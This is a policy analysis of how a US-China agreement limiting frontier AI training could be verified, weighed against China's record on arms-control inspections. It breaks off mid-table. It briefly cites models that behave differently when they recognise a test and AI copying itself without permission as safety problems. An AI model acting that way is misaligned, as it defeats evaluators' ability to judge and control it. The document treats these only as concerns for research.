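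Cameras and seals would show whether anyone had moved chips between visits. Foreign technicians would have to enter the data centers to install and service them. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating cases to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq had remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. A badly placed camera in a data center might record screens or faces. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote video as less effective than a visit, partly because AI can now generate convincing fake footage.

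None of this shows what the chips are computing, but their power use might. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip used for AI, while it was idle, training a model or running a finished one (inference). He then built a detector using only examples of idling and inference. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training he tried to disguise in five ways. When training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

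The sensor reveals when a chip is busy but not the model's weights. It would be difficult to use at scale because the detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a site of 100,000 had its own detector with that error rate, there would be about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips. They would also have to supervise the reference recordings, because the method can fail without warning if the recordings are corrupt.

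Network taps would reveal more, because they copy the data passing between machines, which can include customers' messages and the weights themselves. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a design in which the foreign verifier gets only hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change but can't be turned back into the data. The operator keeps the original data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed computer on the site, which runs agreed checks and releases only the agreed type of result. Information barriers for warheads use the same idea.

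*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would put the recorder on the link between the data center and the outside world. Nobody has yet proved either design against a hostile government. China would still have to let foreigners specify or supply equipment inside its data centers, and a hidden flaw in that equipment could leak everything that passed through it.

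The operator's own logs are easier to collect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to record the chip-hours, user and purpose of every job. They judge the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but think that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. A rival could learn from unredacted logs which research a company considered worth its computing time.

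To test whether a log is true, inspectors could re-run part of a job. They would start from one of the operator's saved copies of the model, repeat the next stretch of training on computers they trusted, and compare the result with the next saved copy. This requires the weights, code and data, the most valuable things a company has, so it would have to happen in a sealed facility. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a data center that both sides have inspected and accept as secure. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) points out that checking that chips do only inference is probably easier than checking that training stays within limits. However, an inference-only rule would not allow any training to continue.

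These technical methods are not ready. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on computation in data centers could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with American and Chinese co-authors, still calls for more research and testing. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David, in Somerville, 2026) says that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would be easier to verify but much harder for China to accept.

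### Undeclared sites and the people who work there

A satellite image or a tip from an employee could lead to a challenge inspection. The inspectors would see whatever else was in the building, which might be a military headquarters. The treaty's threshold would determine how many buildings they could plausibly ask to enter. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets it at 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, so almost any office could come under suspicion. A threshold of 10 megawatts would cover far fewer buildings, since the world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size in 2023, though that was probably an undercount.

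The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to keep inspectors out of a disputed site for four and a half days. An operator would find it hard to remove 10,000 chips and their cooling in that time, but could stop a program in seconds. Inspectors might therefore prove that a secret data center existed without learning what it had been used for.

Interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple, and say their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. China would have to let its engineers talk to foreigners, who might learn trade secrets or try to recruit the engineers as spies. In 2002, China supported a Security Council resolution on Iraq that allowed private interviews, even outside the country.

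The most intrusive proposal also needs no new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, where they could question staff and read internal messages, code and logs. The article concedes that this would expose trade secrets but argues that governments can steal most of them anyway. Even if that is true, a government might still prefer to make the theft difficult.

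### The methods on the ladder

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, complains that people writing about AI confuse IAEA safeguards on civilian programmes with arms control between rival states. The distinction matters for China because it has accepted only safeguards at its nuclear sites. The table includes precedents of both kinds.

| Method | Step on the ladder | Closest precedent | Maturity |
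|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Watching from outside | Counting missile silos | In use, reliable for large sites |
| Electricity records | Data declaration | Annual reports on chemical plants | Usable if utilities cooperate |
| Chip registry | Data declaration | IAEA accounting for nuclear material | Feasible, but no global one exists |
| Location checks | Remote sensors | Test-ban monitoring stations | Prototype |
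| Cameras and seals | Remote sensors, with visits to install them | IAEA cameras and seals | Proven in nuclear plants |
| Counting chips on site | Routine inspection | OPCW visits to chemical plants | Ready |
| Current sensors | Remote sensors inside a sensitive site | IAEA instruments in enrichment plants | Laboratory test |
| Network taps and logs | Between routine inspection and access to the weapon | Resident inspectors at missile plants | Taps are designs, companies already keep logs |
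| Re-running training | Access to the weapon, behind a barrier | Warhead authentication | Research |
| Visits to suspected sites | Challenge inspection | The chemical convention's unused procedure | Ready in practice, but needs a treaty |
| Interviews | Routine or challenge inspection | UN interviews in Iraq | Ready, with uncertain results |
| Whole-lab inspection | Access to the weapon, without a barrier | None; resident missile inspectors saw much less | Needs only consent |

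### A declared 100-megawatt data center

Suppose China declares a data center that draws 100 megawatts. At the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, it could hold about 100,000 H100s, worth roughly $3 billion at 2025 prices. It would hold fewer of the newer chips that each draw more power.

The amount of computing a site can do is

*C = N × p × u × t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *p* the peak speed of each, *u* the share of that speed the site achieves and *t* the time. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If the site achieves 40% of that, it performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in about seven hours. Sixteen H100s would need about five years.

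An inspector could confirm a good deal about this site without seeing any weights:

- The power meter and cooling would show whether the declared size was plausible.
- A random check of 300 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one problem if 1% of the declared chips were missing or fake (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).
- The formula would put a ceiling on the site's computing, about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days at 40% of peak speed.
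- If the current sensors worked at this scale, they would show whether chips were training or only running finished models.
- If the sealed computer worked, it could confirm that a random sample of logged jobs had taken place as described.

To learn what the resulting model could do, the inspector would have to test the model itself, perhaps in the same sealed computer. The visit also would not reveal whether researchers had found a way to train a better model with less computing, or whether China had a second site. Keeping weights secret may matter less in China than in America, since companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, but China would still need to protect unreleased models, training data and military uses.

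### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

The US and Russian governments control about 10,500 nuclear warheads between them, while the world's 20.2 million AI chips belong to many companies, which sell them, rent them out and replace them when they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, the 100-megawatt site would replace more than one chip a day, and inspectors would have to distinguish each repair from a diversion.

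A data center can switch from serving customers to training a model within minutes, while converting a chemical plant takes time and leaves traces. Occasional visits of the kind China accepts at chemical plants would therefore show little about what a data center did in the weeks between them. Uppsala University (2026) concludes that past inspection regimes are insufficient for AI and recommends continuous monitoring, with visits to investigate anomalies. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, so limits on computing would have to fall over time and cover smaller sites, which are harder to find.

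Military and civilian work can share the same chips, which might run a shopping service in the morning and military planning at night. A chemical plant, by contrast, can keep inspectors out of an unrelated military laboratory next door. If the agreement exempted military jobs, a government could label forbidden training as military, but if it covered them, foreign instruments would be monitoring the armed forces' computing. Harack and colleagues think detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years of work.

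Chinese operators also use both American and domestic chips. In early December 2026, the US government still allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, while Congress was close to banning sales of the newer Blackwell chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Location checks built into Nvidia chips would not cover Huawei chips, and American inspectors and Chinese officials would each have little reason to trust a monitoring feature designed by the other country's chipmaker.

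External sensors and taps avoid part of this problem because they can work with chips from any maker. But to calculate how much computing a site had done, inspectors would still need to test samples of each Chinese chip model to measure its real speed. Those tests would show Washington how far China's chip industry had come.

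## What Beijing has said and agreed about AI so far

China has not agreed to let foreigners monitor its AI chips, data centers or training runs. It has agreed with the United States on a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and, by the American account, a rule about military decisions. Chinese officials have said much more about how the world should govern AI, and some Chinese scholars have gone further and written about verification.

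### Agreements with the United States

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania instead of its arms control department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In September, China had declined to endorse a declaration on military AI with a similar line, which about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul. It may have objected to other parts of that text, or preferred to make the promise directly to Washington.

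The Lima statement required little of China, whose nuclear command is already "highly centralized" according to China's State Council Information Office. Outsiders cannot check the promise, and it leaves open how much a leader may rely on AI. If a computer reported incoming missiles and recommended a response, a president with a couple of minutes to decide would still formally be in control.

The Geneva talks did not continue under President Trump. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. Weeks later, Washington had still not issued a matching statement, according to Asia Society. In July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI, Xinhua reported.

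On 20 September, at talks in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel, through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on chips out of the talks, although China had long wanted to reopen that subject. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contained one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal. Six days later, after Xi's visit to the White House, both governments announced that they had agreed to create the channel.

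The American and Chinese announcements used different terms for the technology. The White House described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, as Xinhua reported it, set up a 人工智能对话 ("artificial intelligence dialogue") and a channel for "artificial intelligence incidents". When a reporter asked about the American term, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it respected the wording but continued to say "artificial intelligence".

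The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean AI in general, as the Trump administration seems to. But "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, and under that definition either government could later argue that it did not have to report an accident with an ordinary model.

Neither government has said publicly which incidents would trigger an alert. The Chinese statement was one page long, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called it "light on details". In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

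Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. It is not publicly clear what, if anything, the dialogue's November session settled.

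Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed, at the Shenzhen summit the day before, on a role for humans in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

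The first of those two phrases would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second would probably cover only the decision to launch a large operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi also called for human control of AI at the Shenzhen meeting. That appeal is too general to confirm Bessent's wording.

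| Occasion | Chinese account | American account | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | No matching statement for at least several weeks | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | An "artificial intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | A "super intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | None announced |
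| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi urged human control of AI | Humans in "any military decisions", no autonomy in "major" ones | None announced |

The military understanding would be about as hard to verify as a promise not to aim missiles at a country, because a weapon that requires a person's approval may need only a software change to work without it.

The incident channel could provide real information, but only what the sender chooses to share. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's network, Beijing could send a warning, which might help the hospital contain the damage. It could also stay silent, and nothing announced so far would let Washington ask for the company's logs. In this respect the channel resembles the missile-launch notices that China gives as a courtesy. It could be as easy to suspend as the nuclear consultations that China ended in 2024 over arms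 sales to Taiwan.

Some American specialists think this is the right place to start. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports a discussion in Washington at which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed "selective sharing". The two sides would first share limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on problems such as models that behave differently when they recognise a test. These could make each country's AI safer without binding either to restraint. Sheehan had called this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, partly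 because the data for such negotiations do not exist.

### Who would negotiate for China

It is unclear which Chinese body would lead if talks moved from dialogue to verification. Asia Society lists at least eight with a stake in the subject, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the foreign ministry, the state security ministry and the armed forces. None is clearly in charge of judging the risks of the most advanced models. China's AI safety network, CnAISDA, has technical experts, but such experts often lack the authority to make companies or ministries act on their advice.

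The United States has much the same problem. Its main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot stop a model's release. Asia Society concludes that a leaders' agreement produces "a channel, not a process" unless capable agencies back it.

An AI version of China's permanent office for chemical inspections would need authority over private companies and some way of dealing with military computing. Giving one body that authority would be a better sign that Beijing is seriously interested in verification than further speeches about human control.

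### What Chinese officials want from global rules

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for AI to remain under human control, for tests matched to the level of risk, and for technology that people can audit, supervise and trace. It does not specify who would do the auditing, or whether foreigners could. It also calls for respect for national sovereignty and every country's right to develop AI.

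In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials said it would promote joint innovation, help developing countries catch up and coordinate rules. They did not propose that it carry out inspections. An organisation with a permanent staff might later take on inspections, but the IAEA's founding statute gave it a legal basis for safeguards, and China has suggested nothing comparable for AI.

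The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper on arms control calls for human control of military AI without mentioning verification. It is more specific about what China opposes, objecting to countries that abuse "the concept of national security and export control measures" and rejecting attempts to replace the UN as the place for negotiation. The paper also says arms control should advance step by step, in a manner acceptable to all parties.

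China repeated its complaint about exclusive groups just before the Shenzhen summit, after the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, replied on 16 November that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles around it.

American policy makes China's positions on AI hard to test. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the American laboratory Sandia, found that the two governments disagreed about the role of bodies like the UN in governing AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI. China can therefore support global AI rules, as it supports a biological weapons protocol, without expecting to have to follow them soon. Its AI proposals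 are also much vaguer than its positions in the test-ban talks.

China has nevertheless been more willing than the United States to sign general statements. It joined the declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and a statement on inclusive AI in Paris in February 2025 that the United States refused to sign. Neither document included any right of verification.

### The dispute over chip location checks

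China has reacted in detail to one method of monitoring. In May 2025 American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The aim was to catch people smuggling banned chips into China.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demand for tracking, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

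Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to get in. The next week its security chief, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no "kill switches" either and should not have them, because hackers could use such features too. The regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

State media were harsher. A commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked how China could trust Nvidia and demanded convincing proof of security. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, argued that a chip could contain a remote shutdown function and that Chinese buyers could choose not to buy the H20.

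Part of this concern was reasonable. The checks would help enforce American export law, on terms China had no part in setting. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some server shipments to see whether anyone diverted them to China. A Chinese company could hardly tell from the outside whether an official location feature had a second purpose.

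But the Chinese argument treated a location check and a kill switch as the same thing. A location check only requires the chip to answer a message, while a kill switch lets someone else stop the chip. A chip can have a location check without a kill switch, and engineers from both countries could examine the design. The regulator also had a commercial reason to frighten buyers, since China wanted its companies to use domestic chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

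The summons is therefore good evidence that China would reject location checks that the United States imposed through Nvidia, but much weaker evidence about how it would respond to a jointly designed system that also covered American chips. In the test-ban talks, China objected to American spy satellites but proposed an international satellite network. It has not made a similar proposal for locating chips. The dispute may also have made it harder for such a proposal to win support in Beijing, because Chinese officials and the public first heard of location checks as a form of American sabotage.

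### What Chinese scholars propose

On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Safe AI Forum published Shih and colleagues' paper on verification. Its Chinese authors include Wang Dong, an international relations scholar at Peking University, and Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance. They and their Western co-authors start from goals for governing AI and ask how to turn them into "concrete, checkable claims". For example, a pledge to develop AI responsibly could not be verified, but a claim that a company had run a named test before releasing a model might be.

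The paper discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treats the three as complementary. It also considers how the two countries could research verification tools that both would trust. Such research would address the main weakness of the Nvidia proposal, which is that one side designs the tool and the other has to accept it.

Shih and colleagues want to support "constructive dialogue and mutual learning", but they do not recommend that China admit inspectors. They expect that more capable AI may need more ambitious measures, and they write that practical arrangements will require engagement with public authorities and industry.

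Chinese computer scientists had already asked for work on verification. In September 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, joined Western scientists in Venice in calling for research on how to verify AI safety claims across borders. A statement from a similar meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines that others could verify. Red lines are things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without permission.

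These texts show that scholars in China can discuss verification publicly and sign their names alongside foreigners. They don't establish that officials agree. Chinese research on confirming nuclear warheads, for example, has not led the government to offer its own warheads for inspection. Scholars who oppose foreign monitoring may also see little reason to join such papers, so those who do are probably more sympathetic to it than their colleagues.

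### What Chinese companies already report to the state

China could draw on existing reports to prepare a declaration, because its companies already report a great deal to the government. Since August 2023, anyone offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and then register the service. The internet regulator had registered 346 such services by the end of March 2025.

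The rules also provide for domestic inspections, in which a provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithms work, and must give officials technical help. The officials must protect commercial secrets. An international inspector would need a similar exchange of access for confidentiality, so Chinese companies already have some experience with this kind of arrangement.

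| Domestic rule | What the state learns | What it could add to a declaration | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry, 2022 | The type and purpose of algorithms that recommend or rank content | A list of companies and systems | Says little about computing |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Registered services, test results and, on request, training data | A list of public models | Omits models that companies use only internally |
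| Energy reviews of building projects, 2023 | The expected electricity use of large new sites | A list of data centers | Exempts projects that involve state secrets |
| Cybersecurity incident rules, 2025 | Serious breaches, within hours | Material for the incident channel | Covers harm to networks, not every failure of a model |

The energy reviews may be the most useful of these for an agreement on computing. A project needs its own review if it will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 570 kilowatts, which is enough for several hundred advanced chips. A data center that draws 10 megawatts all year uses more than 17 times the threshold. Chinese officials should therefore have paperwork on new sites far smaller than satellites can reliably find.

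The exemption for state secrets covers the sites that a rival would worry about most. The model rules have a similar gap. They apply only to services for the public, so a company could train a powerful model for its own research or for the military without registering it under them. The required tests also focus on what a model says. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, many of them political or social, and calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. A model could pass these tests and still be able to help with a cyberattack.

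China is in one respect better prepared for declarations than the United States, where companies mostly submit models for government testing voluntarily. Beijing can order its companies to report, and it could extend the existing forms to cover chips and training runs. But all this information now goes to Chinese officials, who decide what to publish, and a foreign government could not tell what they had left out.

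## From the record to a prediction, premise by premise

People who know this history draw opposite conclusions from it about AI. The pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. China has refused intrusive checks on its most important military assets.
2. It will class frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the computing behind them, with those assets.
3. The conditions that led it to refuse still hold.
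4. So it will refuse intrusive checks on frontier AI.

The optimistic argument starts from different cases.

1. China has accepted inspection where the terms were equal, the sites were civilian and refusal would have isolated it.
2. Governments could build an AI agreement with all three features.
3. So China could accept intrusive checks on frontier AI.

The two conclusions are compatible because one is about what China will do and the other about what it could do on terms nobody has offered yet.

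### Testing the pessimistic argument

The premise about past refusals is true of nuclear warheads. It is less clearly true of the test site at Lop Nur, since China signed a treaty that would let 30 other governments send inspectors there over its objection. China has never had to honour that signature, which gives some reason for pessimism. But nobody has made China an offer suited to its smaller force, and even the Soviet Union eventually accepted inspectors after first refusing them.

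It is less certain that China will treat AI like its warheads. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. But Su is an outside analyst and was explaining why China would reject a pause shaped by American companies. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models and civilian regulators collect test results, while no government handles warhead designs that way.

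This openness might end once AI matters more. Governments would probably agree to intrusive monitoring only if they thought advanced AI was extremely powerful, and that belief would also make China guard it more closely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, rightly points out that a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war led states to accept IAEA inspections they might otherwise have considered a breach of sovereignty. But the states that accepted full safeguards were mostly ones without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers kept inspectors away from their bombs, and China, as an AI power, is in a similar position. Fear of AI might therefore make China want an agreement without making it willing to open its best laboratories to inspectors.

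This premise is probably right about military computing, unreleased models and the output of Chinese chip factories, but probably wrong, for now, about the number of chips in a commercial data center. Governments could change that by moving the chips to military sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because this could make verification much harder.

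Some of the conditions behind the refusals clearly persist. China is behind again, this time in AI, where its models trail American ones by about seven months according to the estimate Finke uses. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China also remains suspicious of American equipment. American rules issued in January 2026 require certain Nvidia chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai writes that this has heightened Chinese concern about tampering and backdoors.

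But secrecy would protect different things in AI. China hid its missiles so that they would survive an attack, whereas data center inspections would mainly reveal how advanced its chips are, which would help Washington tighten its export controls. Mutual inspections inside AI companies might help the country that is behind more than the leader, because it could copy the techniques it sees. This would be the opposite of nuclear disclosure, which Chinese officials say favours the stronger side.

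China may also have a reason to want restraint in AI that it lacked in nuclear talks. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the Communist Party thinks it can control its own AI companies and worries more that an American company will rush to release an uncontrollable model. If this guess about the party's thinking is right, China would benefit from inspecting American laboratories.

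The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) objects more broadly that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to avoid their enforcement. Chemical inspections are a closer comparison to AI monitoring than trade is, and China has admitted chemical inspectors for nearly three decades. But the inspections have rarely threatened anything China valued highly, so this record doesn't fully answer the objection.

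Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion covers only checks like the ones China refused. China's secrecy about warheads is a reason to expect it to keep foreigners away from unreleased model weights, but is weak evidence about whether it would allow a foreign electricity meter.

### Testing the optimistic argument

China accepted inspection when the three favourable conditions held, but in those cases a fourth condition also held: it had little to hide. All four held at its chemical plants. China had a great deal to hide at Lop Nur, its nuclear test site, and it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would allow inspections there, but did not ratify it. The military chemical laboratory that China opened to inspectors could be a counterexample, but they would learn little of military value there.

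It would be hard to give an AI agreement all three features at once, and isolation would be the hardest. China stood out in 1996 because every other nuclear power had stopped testing, but as of 2026 no major AI power has stopped development. On 8 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." As long as the US takes that position, China can refuse without harming its reputation.

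Four days later Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. China's foreign ministry dismissed this as fearmongering. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. China was therefore rejecting a plan that would restrain China as well as AI, so its reaction is weak evidence about how it would respond to equal terms. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think the rejection probably reflects geopolitics and could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

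The nearest equivalent to 1996 would be a real slowdown by American companies that outsiders could check, while China raced on. Chinese commentators doubt this will happen. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), said that companies want their rivals to slow down while they keep going themselves. Developing countries might also be slower to criticise China over AI than over nuclear tests, because Chinese companies give them free models.

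*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes to copy the chemical inspectorate, with audits of major data centers and challenge inspections. Such a worldwide body could isolate a country that stayed out. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an agency of American allies without China more likely, partly because those countries fear Chinese espionage. Staying out of that agency could not embarrass China, because China would not have been invited to join.

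Equal terms are easier to write down. In late August 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV published two principles for AI talks, which many observers took for official conditions. The first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the second was that Washington must first prove that any rules bind American companies equally. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has mostly met the second condition, because it has delayed or withdrawn American models while leaving Chinese ones alone. But CCTV also asked for published rules and third-party audits, and Washington keeps its framework for testing models secret.

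An agreement could also limit inspections to civilian sites, such as commercial data centers, and rely on satellites and tips for the rest. Inspectors would then not visit the places where a government would be most likely to cheat. The optimistic argument therefore works best for a modest agreement. Each change that makes the terms easier for China to accept, such as exempting military computing, also makes them less reassuring to the United States.

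### Being locked into second place

If the United States and China stop AI development at the same time, whichever country is ahead will keep its lead. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently second. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal, which presumably means slowing China's AI development by restricting its access to chips.

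The nuclear test ban is a partial counterexample, because China signed it even though the treaty froze an American lead of roughly a thousand tests. But China already had working weapons, and it has not ratified the treaty. Second place may also seem more dangerous in AI if China's leaders believe that the first country to build much better AI will keep its lead permanently.

An economic model shows why that belief matters. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a leader and a follower six months behind can each pause or race. Without monitoring, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but with monitoring both can gain from pausing, because the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves money. This supports the claim in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each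 state, but only if each can catch the other cheating in time.

Gan's example assumes that each country expects half of the eventual "strategic control" whether they race or pause. The lock-in objection is that a pause would give China a smaller share. Suppose China still expects half if it races, but only a smaller share *s* if it pauses. With Gan's other numbers, which are invented for illustration, China's payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.7 + 3.6*s* from pausing, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. A smaller share also makes cheating more tempting, so deterring it takes more monitoring. Under Gan's formula, the agreement fails once *s* drops below about 43%, so a fairly small expected loss is enough to prevent a deal. Gan leaves out any harm to security from the monitoring itself.

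The terms can reduce this fear. Unlike a freeze, a common ceiling on training would require the leader to cut back while the follower may still be able to expand, but Washington would then be the one to complain. A time limit, such as two years, would also help because the pause would not be permanent. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke would also let countries withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

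Threats are riskier. China depends partly on foreign chips. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, China has approved some imports of Nvidia's H200, though the Chinese company Zhipu built a recent model with Huawei chips. Tighter export controls would hurt China now, but they would also push its companies to replace American chips faster and confirm Chinese suspicions of arms control. Pressure on China over nuclear tests worked partly because it didn't come only from Washington.

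The threat is credible only if Washington can also promise to lift it. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, the American government could bargain over its chip controls or enforce them harder, but will more likely do something in between. Sheehan opposes any trade of Chinese safety measures for chips because he argues that safety work done as a half-hearted concession would fail. That is a good argument about research, but it applies less to a limit on computing, which inspectors can check whatever China's motive for accepting it.

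### How far the cases should move an estimate

The record consists of about ten cases, which are not independent of one another. The same government made all the decisions, often with the same rival in mind, and one event, such as the search of the *Yin He*, may have influenced several. Most of the acceptances date from the 1990s, when China was poorer and its leaders were more eager to join international institutions. Which cases exist also depends on what other governments chose to propose.

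Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. It says that

*odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio*

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Take the claim that China would accept remote monitoring of declared data centers under an equal agreement with the United States, and start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

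China's record includes four refusals: warhead limits, visits to suspected biological sites, the laboratory audits in Wuhan and the suspended nuclear consultations. If the refusals are independent and each is twice as likely when the claim is false, together they would multiply the odds that it is true by (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. Starting from even odds, that would leave a probability of 6%.

The cases overlap, so they should count as fewer independent ones. By a rough rule from survey statistics, *n* cases with an average correlation *r* count as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the four refusals count as 1.6. The ratio should also be lower, say 1.5 instead of 2, because the cases are old and concern a different subject. The estimate also includes three acceptances (the chemical plants, the test-ban signature and the 1997 border agreement), which count as 1.5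 cases by the same rule. Their ratio is only 1.25 because China risked less in most of them.

| What the calculation includes | Multiply the odds by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 50% |
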